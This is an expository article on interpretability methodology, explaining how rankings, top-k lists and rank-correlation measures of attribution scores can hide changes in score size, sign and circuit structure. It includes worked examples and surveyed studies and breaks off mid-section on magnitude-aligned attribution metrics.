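# Ordinal summaries in interpretability: what rankings and top-k lists can hide

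## What interpretability researchers rank, and what they infer from it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Large networks contain billions of numbers, so an explanation is nearly always a selection, such as the ten inputs that matter most or the twenty sentences that some internal part responds to most strongly. These selections are ordinal summaries, which keep the order of the items, or only record which items made the list, and drop the values used to rank them.

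Suppose a company retrains a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, using newer reviews, and then recalculates how much each word contributes to the results. The ten most important words and their order haven't changed, so the team reports that the model's reasoning is unchanged. This inference goes well beyond the list, which shows which words contribute most but not how the network computes. What would have to be true of the network for an unchanged list to support the team's conclusion?

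Researchers do infer from similar rankings that models work in similar ways, though usually cautiously. *From behavioral signals to therapy management*, a clinical report on an AI workflow for patient care, found broadly consistent importance rankings on its training data and on later data, and took this as support for the model's reliance on stable signal patterns. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares language models before and after training to follow instructions. The two versions share many of their top-ranked internal connections, which the paper interprets as a sign that the extra training preserves some of the circuit structure.

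### The parts of a model

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". A language model gives every candidate next word a raw score, called a logit. The logit difference is the average logit of words like "great" minus the average logit of words like "terrible", so it is positive when words like "great" score higher on average.

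The model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces that one. Activations change with every prompt, unlike the weights, which are set during training. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each word position has a list of activations called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to those values. Because the outputs are summed, researchers can try to split the final score into contributions from separate parts of the model, such as attention heads, which move information from one word position to another.

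Other parts are neurons. A neuron's activation at a given word is one number, which depends on how well the incoming activations match a fixed pattern of weights. The neuron then adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by that number. Occasionally a single unit has an obvious meaning. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a unit in an older type of network whose value at the end of a film review fell into one of two well-separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

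"Feature" has two meanings. In work on input attribution, a feature is an item of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a column in a table of patients. In work on the inside of networks, it is a property, such as "this review is favourable", that the network represents, often as a direction across many neurons. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. As a result, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of superposition.

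A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to pull such directions apart. It takes a list of activations $x$, computes a much longer list $a$ in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds $x$ from it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the standard form:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

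Here $\sigma$ typically sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $a$ belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE's dictionary, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. On the film prompt, one latent might be active on "incredible" and "enjoyed" and zero elsewhere.

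To find out what a latent or a neuron responds to, researchers commonly run the model over a large body of text, sort the passages from highest to lowest activation and read the first twenty or so. These passages are called the unit's maximally activating examples. If they are all gushing reviews, the researcher labels the unit "praise". The examples are also an ordinal summary, because they are chosen by rank, and they include nothing from the middle of the activation range.

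### Scores and interventions

To rank words, neurons or latents by importance, a researcher needs a number for each. An attribution score is such a number: how much an item contributed to an output, according to a given method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define a method of this kind as a function that takes a model $f$ and an input with $d$ features and returns $d$ scores, $a_1, \dots, a_d$. Many methods also impose a condition called completeness, under which the scores must add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on a neutral baseline:

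$$f(x) - f(\hat{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i$$

In this formula, $\hat{x}$ is the baseline, not an SAE's reconstruction. The formula is one equation with $d$ unknowns, so infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it. Each method adds its own requirements to narrow the choice, so two respectable methods can give the same word different scores on the same prompt.

Interventions get at importance more directly. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures how the output changes. In activation patching, the replacement comes from another input. Run the model on the prompt with "horrible" and "hated", but give one attention head the activation it had on the prompt with "incredible" and "enjoyed". If the logit difference moves back towards "great", that head carries information about the opinion. Zhang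 and colleagues write both operations in one formula,

$$\Delta F(o) = F(do(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o)$$

where $F$ is the output of interest, $o$ the component and $\tilde{o}$ the value that the researcher forces on it. Such tests are slow, because each component needs its own run of the model. Ranking by the size of the activation is far cheaper, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, a large activation need not have a large effect: a later layer may cancel it.

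Steering pushes the model instead of removing something from it. The researcher adds a chosen direction $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, use

$$h' = h + s\,\eta\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

with $s$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and $\eta$ between 0.01 and 0.05, which makes the push 1 to 5 percent of the activation's own length. If $v$ is a sentiment direction, a push one way should favour "great" and a push the other way "terrible". The same authors give the reason for going to this trouble: a model may encode information about an emotion without using it to predict sentiment.

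A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose to explain a behaviour. For the film prompt, Tigges and colleagues propose a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads move sentiment from the adjective and verb to the last "movie" in the prompt. Others move it from there, and directly from the adjective and verb, to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. To test a circuit, researchers replace the signals from everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

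### Why the results come out as rankings

The most obvious reason to rank features is that there are too many to inspect, so taking the top $k$ by some importance score is a standard step. In one example from Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components*, a small layer of 512 neurons yields more than 4,000 features. Zhang and colleagues put the usual size of an SAE at 16 to 128 times the width of the activations it reconstructs. For a model with activations 4,096 wide, that is 65,536 to 524,288 latents at a single point in the network. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also observes that steering, circuit analysis and manual inspection often depend on picking out specific features, and an average over all features is little help with that.

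Different attribution methods can report scores in different units. LIME, a popular method, returns the coefficients of a simple linear model that imitates the real one near a given input, whereas SHAP, its main alternative, returns shares of the predicted probability. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution tools at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 of them held that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. A ranking has no unit, so it looks like the natural basis for comparison. The interviewees typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features, and 21 of them called that set "the most critical piece of information".

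The scale of scores can also differ between models. If retraining doubles every logit, scores proportional to the logits double too, although the model still gives the same word the highest logit on every prompt. A ranking of the scores stays the same, which is useful for some purposes.

These are decent reasons, but they apply less strongly to the retrained classifier, because there the team used one method on two versions of one model. It could have put both sets of scores on a common scale and compared the values, but it reported only the order and so discarded information.

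Monitoring software can discard the same information. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a tool (closed to new customers since July 2026) that compares a model's attribution ranking on live data with its ranking on training data, and raises an alert when the agreement score falls below 0.90. The formula gives more weight to features with high training scores, but it uses only the order of the live scores. If every live score were a tenth of its training value, the agreement score would still be 1.

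### Three claims that sound alike

"The model still works the same way" can mean that the same items matter most, that they matter as much as before, or that they work through the same connections. A stable top-ten list is direct evidence for the first claim, but the other two need separate evidence.

Take three words from the film prompt and invent attribution scores for them, before and after retraining:

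| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| incredible | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| enjoyed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| movie | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The order and the total are the same, but if the model simply adds up the contributions of its words, deleting "movie" now lowers the score by 30 percent instead of 3 percent. The retrained model scores a review as considerably more positive just for containing the word "movie". That would be a serious fault in a classifier of film reviews, and no ranking of these three words would show it.

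Researchers often rank by absolute value, which hides the sign of each score as well as its size. A word whose score changes from $+2.0$ to $-2.0$ keeps its rank even though its effect has reversed. Some applied work checks rank, size and sign separately. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* counts a feature as a stable predictor only if, over 100 resamplings of the training data, it appears in the top 10 at least 90 percent of the time, the size of its score varies by less than 30 percent relative to its mean, and its direction agrees in at least 85 percent of the samples.

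Two sets of scores can be nearly identical and still produce different rankings. Two words with scores of 1.00 and 1.01 can swap places after a change too small to matter. So a changed ranking is not in itself evidence of a changed mechanism, and comparing models by rank alone can hide a real difference or suggest one that isn't there.

Connections between components are harder to see from a ranking. A model might prefer "great" by 3.0 and have two attention heads, A and B, that matter to the result. In one version, A moves the sentiment from "incredible" to "movie", and B moves it from "movie" to the end of the prompt. In the other, each head carries the sentiment from "incredible" to the end by itself, and a later neuron favours "great" only when both signals arrive. In both versions, removing either head reduces the preference by the full 3.0, so any ranking of the components by ablation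 effect is the same. The difference appears only if one cuts the connection from A to B and leaves both heads in place. The preference then disappears in the first version and stays at 3.0 in the second. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a list of retained components cannot distinguish circuits that connect those components differently.

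### When a mechanism counts as preserved

Taken together, the three claims give a working definition. A mechanism is preserved when the same components affect the output through the same connections, by about the same amount, under the interventions that matter to the claim. In the notation used above for ablation and patching, with $I$ as the set of relevant interventions (some of them on single connections) and $\varepsilon$ as the largest difference one is willing to ignore,

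$$|\Delta F_{\text{new}}(i) - \Delta F_{\text{old}}(i)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \in I$$

Identifying "the same components" in two models is straightforward when the new model started from the old one's weights, because neuron 300 in the new model descends from neuron 300 in the old one. Networks that began training from different random weights have no such correspondence, so researchers have to match their components by similarity and provide evidence for the matching. An SAE's dictionary may also differ from the model it describes. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) compares retrained SAEs but acknowledges that their agreement, however high, cannot settle whether the method finds the features that the model itself uses.

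Interventions are included because two models can agree on ordinary inputs but behave differently once someone intervenes. This standard is demanding, but other researchers use similar ones. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest requires only that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. The fifth requires that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires that the account predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise reserves the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for cases with evidence that the proposed variables and dependencies capture computation the original model uses, while allowing that a feature can be useful for control without meeting this standard.

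Which interventions matter depends on how the conclusion will be used. The ranking is enough if the film company only wants to publish the words that most influence its classifier. To reuse a steering direction that it tuned on the old model, the company needs to know that applying it at the same strength to the new model changes the output by about as much. A ranking is evidence for that only where something else, such as a wide gap between the scores, links the order of the effects to their size.

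## What rank correlation and top-k overlap leave out

Researchers usually compare two rankings by calculating an agreement score, with formulas that come mostly from statistics and research on search engines. All the common formulas can give the maximum score even when the numbers behind the two rankings differ drastically.

Suppose we rank $n$ items, such as words or attention heads. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be their attribution scores before retraining and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ their scores afterwards. The highest score gets rank 1, and we assume for now that there are no ties.

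### Five ways to compare two rankings

Spearman's rho uses the differences between ranks. If item $i$ has rank $R_i$ before and $R'_i$ after, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - R'_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's tau counts pairs of items instead. A pair is concordant if the same item ranks higher both times, and discordant if the order flips. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

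$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Both measures run from $-1$ for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings. Rho squares the differences in rank, so a long move by one item lowers it more than a few swaps between neighbours do. Moving the first of five items to last place gives a rho of 0 and a tau of 0.2, whereas swapping first with second and third with fourth gives a rho of 0.8 and a tau of 0.6. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) use both to test whether attributions stay stable when the input changes slightly. They choose tau for individual explanations, because it is more sensitive to local swaps, and rho for overall trends.

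These two formulas need a full ranking of the same items, but many papers publish only the top $k$. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring items before and after, the two simplest comparisons are

$$\text{intersection} = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}, \qquad \text{Jaccard overlap} = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}$$

Two top-ten lists with eight items in common share 80 percent of their items but have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.67, because their union contains twelve items. A paper that reports "80 percent overlap" should therefore name the measure it uses.

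Neither formula depends on the order within the list, so both give 1 for a top-ten list and its exact reverse. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, object that a comparison of this kind treats two such lists as very close. They instead extend Kendall's count of discordant pairs to every item on either list. An item on a list must rank above any item missing from it, so most pairs can be classified as concordant or discordant. If both items in a pair appear on one list and neither appears on the other, the user has to choose a penalty between 0 and 1.

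Fagin and colleagues also suggest cutting both lists at several depths and combining the results. Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, does this at every depth $d$, with weights that shrink further down the list:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. With $p = 0.9$ the first ten depths carry 65 percent of the weight, and with $p = 0.5$ they carry 99.9 percent. The measure suits incomplete lists and lists with only some items in common. If a paper prints only the top 20 of each ranking, the formula still gives lower and upper bounds, which can only tighten as more places become available.

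How much two rankings appear to agree can depend on the metric. Suppose two long rankings have the same top ten items in opposite orders and are identical from the eleventh place down. The fraction of top-10 items they share is 1, tau for those ten items is $-1$, and rank-biased overlap with $p = 0.9$ is about 0.51.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, used rank-biased overlap to measure how much they could change LIME's explanations of text classifiers. In one example, they replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" in a patient's description of symptoms. The word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh in the explanation, although the classifier still predicted peptic ulcers. The weights in rank-biased overlap depend only on depth in the ranking, so two explanations with the same order and very different LIME coefficients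 get an overlap of 1. Burger and colleagues nevertheless describe it as meeting all their requirements, which included taking account of the importance scores as well as the places.

### Changes that leave every measure at 1

The same is true of the other four measures. Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function, meaning that $g(x) > g(y)$ whenever $x > y$. For example, $g$ might double every score or compress them all into the range between 0.99 and 1. If $b_i = g(a_i)$ for every item, no two items change places. All rank differences are zero, no pair is discordant, and $A_d = B_d$ at every depth, so all five measures equal 1.

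Conversely, if two sets of scores have the same order, some strictly increasing function turns one into the other. Plotting each $b_i$ against its $a_i$ and joining the points with straight lines gives one such function. So a rho or tau of 1 shows that such a function exists, but gives no information about which one it is.

For example, five attention heads might contribute 5.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 to a film classifier's score for a favourable review, and 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0.2 after retraining. The order is the same, so all five measures are 1. But the first head's share of the total has fallen from 57 percent to 31 percent, and it now contributes barely more than the second and third. The total has also dropped from 8.7 to 6.7, so if the company automatically features any review that scores above 7, this one no longer qualifies.

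Measures that use the scores themselves do respond to this change. The two most common are Pearson correlation and cosine similarity,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}, \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average scores. Here Pearson is about 0.71 and cosine about 0.86. But these have blind spots too. Pearson stays at 1 if every score is multiplied by the same positive number, if the same amount is added to every score, or both. Cosine stays at 1 under multiplication by a positive number, but generally not under addition.

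Either kind of change can move the classifier's total from 8.7 to 6.7, just as the original change did. One way is to subtract 0.4 from each of the five contributions, and another is to multiply each of them by 0.77:

| Change to (5.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2) | New total | Rho and tau | Pearson | Cosine | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes (2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5, 0.2) | 6.7 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
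| Subtract 0.4 from each | 6.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Multiply each by 0.77 | 6.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

All three changes take the review below the threshold of 7. Subtracting 0.4 also flips the sign of the last head's contribution, from $+0.2$ to $-0.2$, but the Pearson correlation stays at 1. The mean absolute difference, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |a_i-b_i|$, measures the size of the changes and is zero only when every score stays the same. It requires both sets of scores to be in the same units.

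Two sets of scores that rank items identically can also rank them differently once the same numbers are added to both. Bhamidipati and Pal (2009) show this in *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking* with an example that carries over easily to a transformer. Suppose an attention head adds 0.7 to the logit of "great" and 0.4 to that of "terrible", and after retraining it adds 0.6 and 0.5. The head ranks "great" above "terrible" in both models. If a later layer then adds 0.3 to "great" and 0.5 to "terrible" in both, the totals are 1.0 and 0.9 in the old model but 0.9 and 1.0 in the new one, so "terrible" now ranks first. Transformers add up contributions like this at every layer, so the size of the gap between a component's contributions to two words can matter as much as their order.

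Bhamidipati and Pal turn the example into a measure. For each pair of items, they calculate the probability that the two sets of scores would order the pair differently if the same random scores, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, were added to both sets. The probability is 16 percent for the example's margins of 0.3 and 0.1, and 38.5 percent for margins of 0.8 and 0.1. An ordinary rank comparison treats the two cases as the same. They concede that ranks are enough if the ranking is all that anyone will use. Their method first rescales each set of scores to run from 0 to 1, so it discards the same information as Pearson correlation.

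### How far scores can move before the list changes

If scores move only slightly, a top-k list can still change, but only when the items around the cut-off are close together. Write $a_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th highest score. The rank gap at the cut-off is

$$\gamma_k = a_{(k)} - a_{(k+1)}$$

If every score changes by less than $\gamma_k/2$, the top-$k$ set stays the same. Each item in the set started at $a_{(k)}$ or higher, so it finishes above $a_{(k)} - \gamma_k/2$, the midpoint between the two scores at the cut-off. Every other item started at $a_{(k+1)}$ or lower, so it finishes below $a_{(k+1)} + \gamma_k/2$, which is the same midpoint. The order within the set may still change, unless the score changes are also less than half the smallest gap between scores in the set.

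This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with five heads, the gap between third and fourth place is 0.5, so the top three must stay the same if every contribution moves by less than 0.25. The first head's contribution fell by 2.9, and the top three still stayed the same.

So the result lets us infer a stable list from small score changes, but interpretability researchers usually want to infer the converse, that the scores changed little because the list is stable. A wide gap in the old model doesn't help with that, because it only makes the list harder to change. It does make a changed list more informative, because at least one score must have moved by half the gap or more. Reporting the gap for both models is better still, since readers then know by how much the top $k$ exceed everything else in each. But a gap is a difference between scores, so a report that includes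 it is no longer purely ordinal.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, apply similar reasoning to small changes in the input. Let $h(x,i,j)$ be the gap between the attribution scores of features $i$ and $j$ on input $x$, and let $H_i$ be the derivative of feature $i$'s score with respect to the input. They prove that no pair of features changes places as long as the change to the input, $\delta$, satisfies

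$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \min_{i,j} \frac{h(x,i,j)}{\max_{x'} \|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|_2}$$

The ratio is the gap between two scores divided by the fastest rate at which they can approach each other. Chen and colleagues therefore train networks to have wide gaps and slowly changing attributions.

They also argue for rank measures over numerical distance, on the grounds that users see only the top few features. In one example, a person's features have importance scores of 1.2 for savings, 0.8 for income, 0.7 for education, 0.4 for spouse, 0.2 for age and 0.1 for race. One altered explanation lowers income to 0.3 and raises spouse to 0.7, so spouse replaces income in the top three. A second lowers several scores but keeps the same top three. The first is slightly closer to the original by Euclidean distance, at 0.58 against 0.60. This argument is good for judging whether a user would see a different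 explanation, but weaker for judging whether the network computes its answer differently. In the second explanation, savings fell from 1.2 to 0.7, which a top-three list doesn't show.

Numerical measures can also mislead when scores are close together. If three items have scores of 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, and these become 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, then tau is $-1$, the lowest possible value, although no score has moved by more than 0.02. Rho is also $-1$, and so is Pearson, because it subtracts the mean and leaves only the tiny differences. Cosine is 0.9999. Replacing a rank correlation with Pearson therefore does not fix oversensitivity to near-ties. The mean absolute difference, about 0.013, better reflects how little the scores changed.

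### Signs, ties, near-zero items and averages

Choices made before calculating the agreement score can matter as much as the formula. One is whether to rank by absolute value, as Mikriukov and colleagues do. This hides reversals of sign, but a top-k list of signed scores can omit large negative contributions. Among contributions of 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and $-4.0$, the top two signed scores are 3.0 and 1.0, so the list leaves out the largest influence, $-4.0$.

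Ranking by absolute value also changes which transformations preserve the order. Adding 3 to scores of $-2$ and 1 gives 1 and 4. The signed order stays the same, but the order by absolute value reverses.

Ties are common in real data. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) found that on average 26 percent of the documents in search results submitted to a series of public trials between 2009 and 2014 shared their score with another document. Software often breaks such ties by document number, which inflates the agreement between two rankings by putting tied documents in the same arbitrary order in both. Breaking ties at random avoids this bias but adds noise.

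Statisticians have two standard corrections for Kendall's tau. Tau-a is the average result over all the ways of breaking the ties, and it suits comparisons against a reference ranking. Tau-b is for two rankings of equal standing. It adjusts for the information lost to ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_a)(N-T_b)}}, \qquad N = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Here $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each set of scores. Tied pairs count as neither concordant nor discordant. Corsi and Urbano derive corresponding versions of rank-biased overlap.

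In interpretability the problem is most obvious with sparse autoencoders, because most latents are exactly zero on any given prompt. For example, a dictionary of 1,000 latents might have ten active on a prompt in the old model and ten entirely different ones in the new model. If the software breaks ties by index number, the 980 latents that are zero in both models line up in the same order, and tau comes out at about 0.96, which looks like near-perfect agreement. Tau-b for the same data is $-0.01$.

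Near-zero effects can dominate a rank correlation even when there are no ties. Suppose 10 of 1,000 components have large effects and the other 990 have tiny ones that are mostly noise. If the top ten keep their places while the noise reshuffles the rest, Kendall's tau will be about 0.02, because 98 percent of all pairs consist of two unimportant components. If the top ten instead reverse their order and the rest stay put, tau is 0.9998. A rank correlation over all the components therefore mostly measures the order of the tail. Top-k overlap and rank-biased overlap avoid this by giving the tail little or no weight, but they can then miss a large number of small effects changing together.

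Finally, researchers usually average over many inputs, either before or after ranking. Suppose an attention head contributes 3.0 on every prompt in the old model. In the new model, it contributes 6.0 on half of the prompts and nothing on the others. Its average is still 3.0, so comparing the averages by rank or size doesn't reveal the change. A second head that contributes 1.0 on every prompt in both models ranks below the first on average, but in the new model it is more important on half of the prompts.

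Averaging agreement scores instead of contributions has a similar drawback. For a ranking of five items, a mean tau of 0.8 could come from one swap between neighbours on every prompt, or from perfect agreement on 90 percent of prompts and complete reversal on the other 10 percent. If that 10 percent are all the sarcastic reviews, for example, the average hides a specific and important failure. Showing the distribution of tau across prompts would distinguish the two cases.

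### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they asked what they could legitimately do with numbers from intelligence tests and loudness judgements. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the changes that leave their meaning intact. On a ratio scale such as length, the only such change is multiplying by a positive constant, as in converting inches to feet. An interval scale such as temperature in Celsius also allows adding a constant. An ordinal scale such as the hardness of minerals allows any change that preserves order, because the numbers show only which of two minerals is harder. In Stevens's view, a statistic is appropriate to a scale if it is invariant under the changes the scale allows. The median is therefore appropriate for ordinal data, since the middle item stays in the middle, but the mean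 is not.

Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, extended this from statistics to statements, arguing that a numerical claim is empirically meaningful only if no permitted change of scale changes whether it is true. He imagines a psychologist whose test scores are only ordinal and who proposes that people with a higher ratio of score to age have a higher IQ. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, so the older child has the higher ratio. Replacing the 3 with a 6 preserves the order of the scores but gives the younger child the higher ratio, so the hypothesis cannot be meaningful for ordinal scores.

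The same test applies to conclusions about a network. A conclusion drawn from a ranking alone must remain true under every order-preserving change of the scores, including the change from (5.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2) to (2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5, 0.2). "The first head contributes more than the second" passes. "The first head contributes more than half of the total" fails, and so does "removing the first head would take this review below 7", if the contributions are additive. "The model relies on its heads to the same extent as before" also fails, and people tend to mean something close to this when they write that a mechanism is unchanged.

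Contributions to a logit difference have a unit and a meaningful zero, and under the completeness condition they add up to a change in the output, so they belong on a ratio scale in Stevens's classification. Researchers lose the information about size when they choose to report only ranks. LIME and SHAP scores have different units, so a ranking may be the most that anyone can defend when comparing them, in which case the conclusions have to be limited to order.

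Stevens had a reservation about rank correlation because he thought it assumed equal intervals between successive ranks. This is a fair description of the formula for rho, which counts a move from first to second place as much as a move from 501st to 502nd. Tau doesn't depend on the distance between ranks, although it too gives every pair equal weight. Both pass his invariance test because an order-preserving change of the scores leaves them unchanged, but this doesn't make the distance between two ranks a measure of anything in the model.

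Statisticians have disputed Stevens's rule ever since. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, reports the main objection, that statistical procedures make assumptions about how numbers are distributed but not about where they came from. *On Measurement Scales* (2022) instead argues that the division between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse once one defines it by what researchers believe about their data. A team might know, for instance, that first place is far ahead of second and that second and third are close, without trusting the exact scores. This is worth reporting because a ranking leaves it out.

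Hand thinks that much of the dispute comes from a confusion between describing data well enough to predict from them and representing an underlying mechanism. Prediction can succeed without any understanding of the mechanism, so a rank statistic used for prediction only has to have predicted well in the past. If stable rankings have reliably gone together with stable accuracy in past versions of the film classifier, the company can reasonably treat a change in the rankings as a warning that accuracy may have changed too, whatever scale the scores are on. But that record doesn't show that the classifier still works in the same way, which is a claim about the mechanism.

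## Order and size in attribution scores

The formulas show that comparing attributions by order and by size can give different results, but finding out how often this happens with real attributions requires data. Several research groups have compared the same attributions both ways, for text, images and tables of patient or borrower records. The two comparisons sometimes lead to opposite conclusions, and the one based on size does not always give the better answer.

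### Agreement between attribution methods

The best-known case is a dispute about attention weights, which set how much information a network takes from each word position. Many researchers read these weights as a ranking of words by importance. In 2019 Jain and Wallace tested this reading on recurrent networks, an older design. They calculated the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the attention weights and the scores from two simple attribution methods, found it was weak, and concluded that attention is not explanation. Other researchers then began to judge new methods by their rank agreement with established ones.

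In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) objected that the established methods don't agree with each other either. They compared attention with five attribution methods on five text datasets. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, the average tau between attention and the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. The attribution methods agreed with each other only slightly more. Apart from two pairs of closely related methods, no pair exceeded 0.29 on any dataset. LIME and DeepLIFT, both in common use, had a tau of 0.003 on one dataset. A low correlation with either of them is therefore poor evidence against attention, and Neely and colleagues called on researchers to stop using rank correlation for this purpose.

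Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, put part of the blame on tau itself, because it is so sensitive to near-ties and to the many words with scores near zero. Their illustration uses invented scores from two methods for a seven-word review:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
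| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Both methods give nearly all the credit to "great", but they rank the other six words in opposite orders. This makes 15 of the 21 pairs discordant, so tau is $-0.43$, while Pearson's $r$ is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues recommend $r$ over tau because they think relative importance matters more for agreement than exact order.

They tested this with four attribution methods, four datasets and two models (a recurrent network and DistilBERT). Pearson was consistently higher than tau. For example, two related methods had a tau of 0.68 and a Pearson correlation of 0.94 for the recurrent network on IMDB film reviews. The researchers consider the Pearson values a better estimate of the true agreement.

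That inference is weak, because the two coefficients run on different scales. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, then

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

so a Pearson correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a tau of 0.44 with no near-ties or long tails involved. In one of their comparisons Pearson is 0.64 and tau is 0.43, almost exactly the expected difference. For the pair on IMDB the formula predicts 0.78, so there tau is lower than the difference in scale can explain. IMDB reviews are long and full of unimportant words, which fits the authors' account of the problem.

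Agreement between methods on DistilBERT also remains low when measured with Pearson correlation instead of tau. The correlation between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which averages the output's gradient on a path from a baseline to the real input, was only 0.20 to 0.27. Neely and colleagues had also calculated Pearson correlations and found results similar to those for tau. Jukić and colleagues have a good argument against tau as a measure, but the disagreement it showed was mostly real.

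The choice of measure matters more in another of their experiments. They retrained the models with a penalty, called conicity, that discourages the network from representing every word in a similar way, and checked whether the attribution methods agreed better. For the recurrent network on one dataset, average tau fell from 0.52 to 0.48 while Pearson rose from 0.66 to 0.70. On IMDB, tau rose from 0.47 to 0.52 while Pearson fell from 0.72 to 0.64. The shifts are small, but in both cases the two coefficients support opposite conclusions about whether agreement improved.

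Researchers still often use rank correlation as evidence that a method is reliable. *Auditing shortcut learning and misclassification in artificial intelligence-based breast cancer genomic subtyping* compares a simplified version of SHAP with the standard one and describes a Spearman correlation of 0.91 as "excellent concordance". The standard scores came from an equivalent model, so comparing the values directly would have been more informative.

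### Perturbation tests and the order of pixels

Perturbation tests check an attribution against the model's behaviour instead of against another attribution. In an insertion test, the researcher starts with a blurred image, restores the original pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the model's probability for the original class after each step. A good attribution should raise that probability quickly, so the score is the area under the probability curve. A deletion test starts with the intact image and blacks out pixels in the same order, so a smaller area is better.

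The standard tests of attribution maps use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) prove that adding a constant to every pixel's attribution doesn't change a map's score on these tests. Nor does any other change that preserves the order, so a map that gives the background almost as much credit as the object can score as well as one that gives the background none.

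Their alternative, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, starts with the ordinary insertion test and rescales the model's response to run from 0 to 1. Call the response after $k$ steps $MR_k$. The second quantity, the density response, is the share of the total attribution that belongs to the pixels restored so far:

$$DR_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|A_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|A_i|}$$

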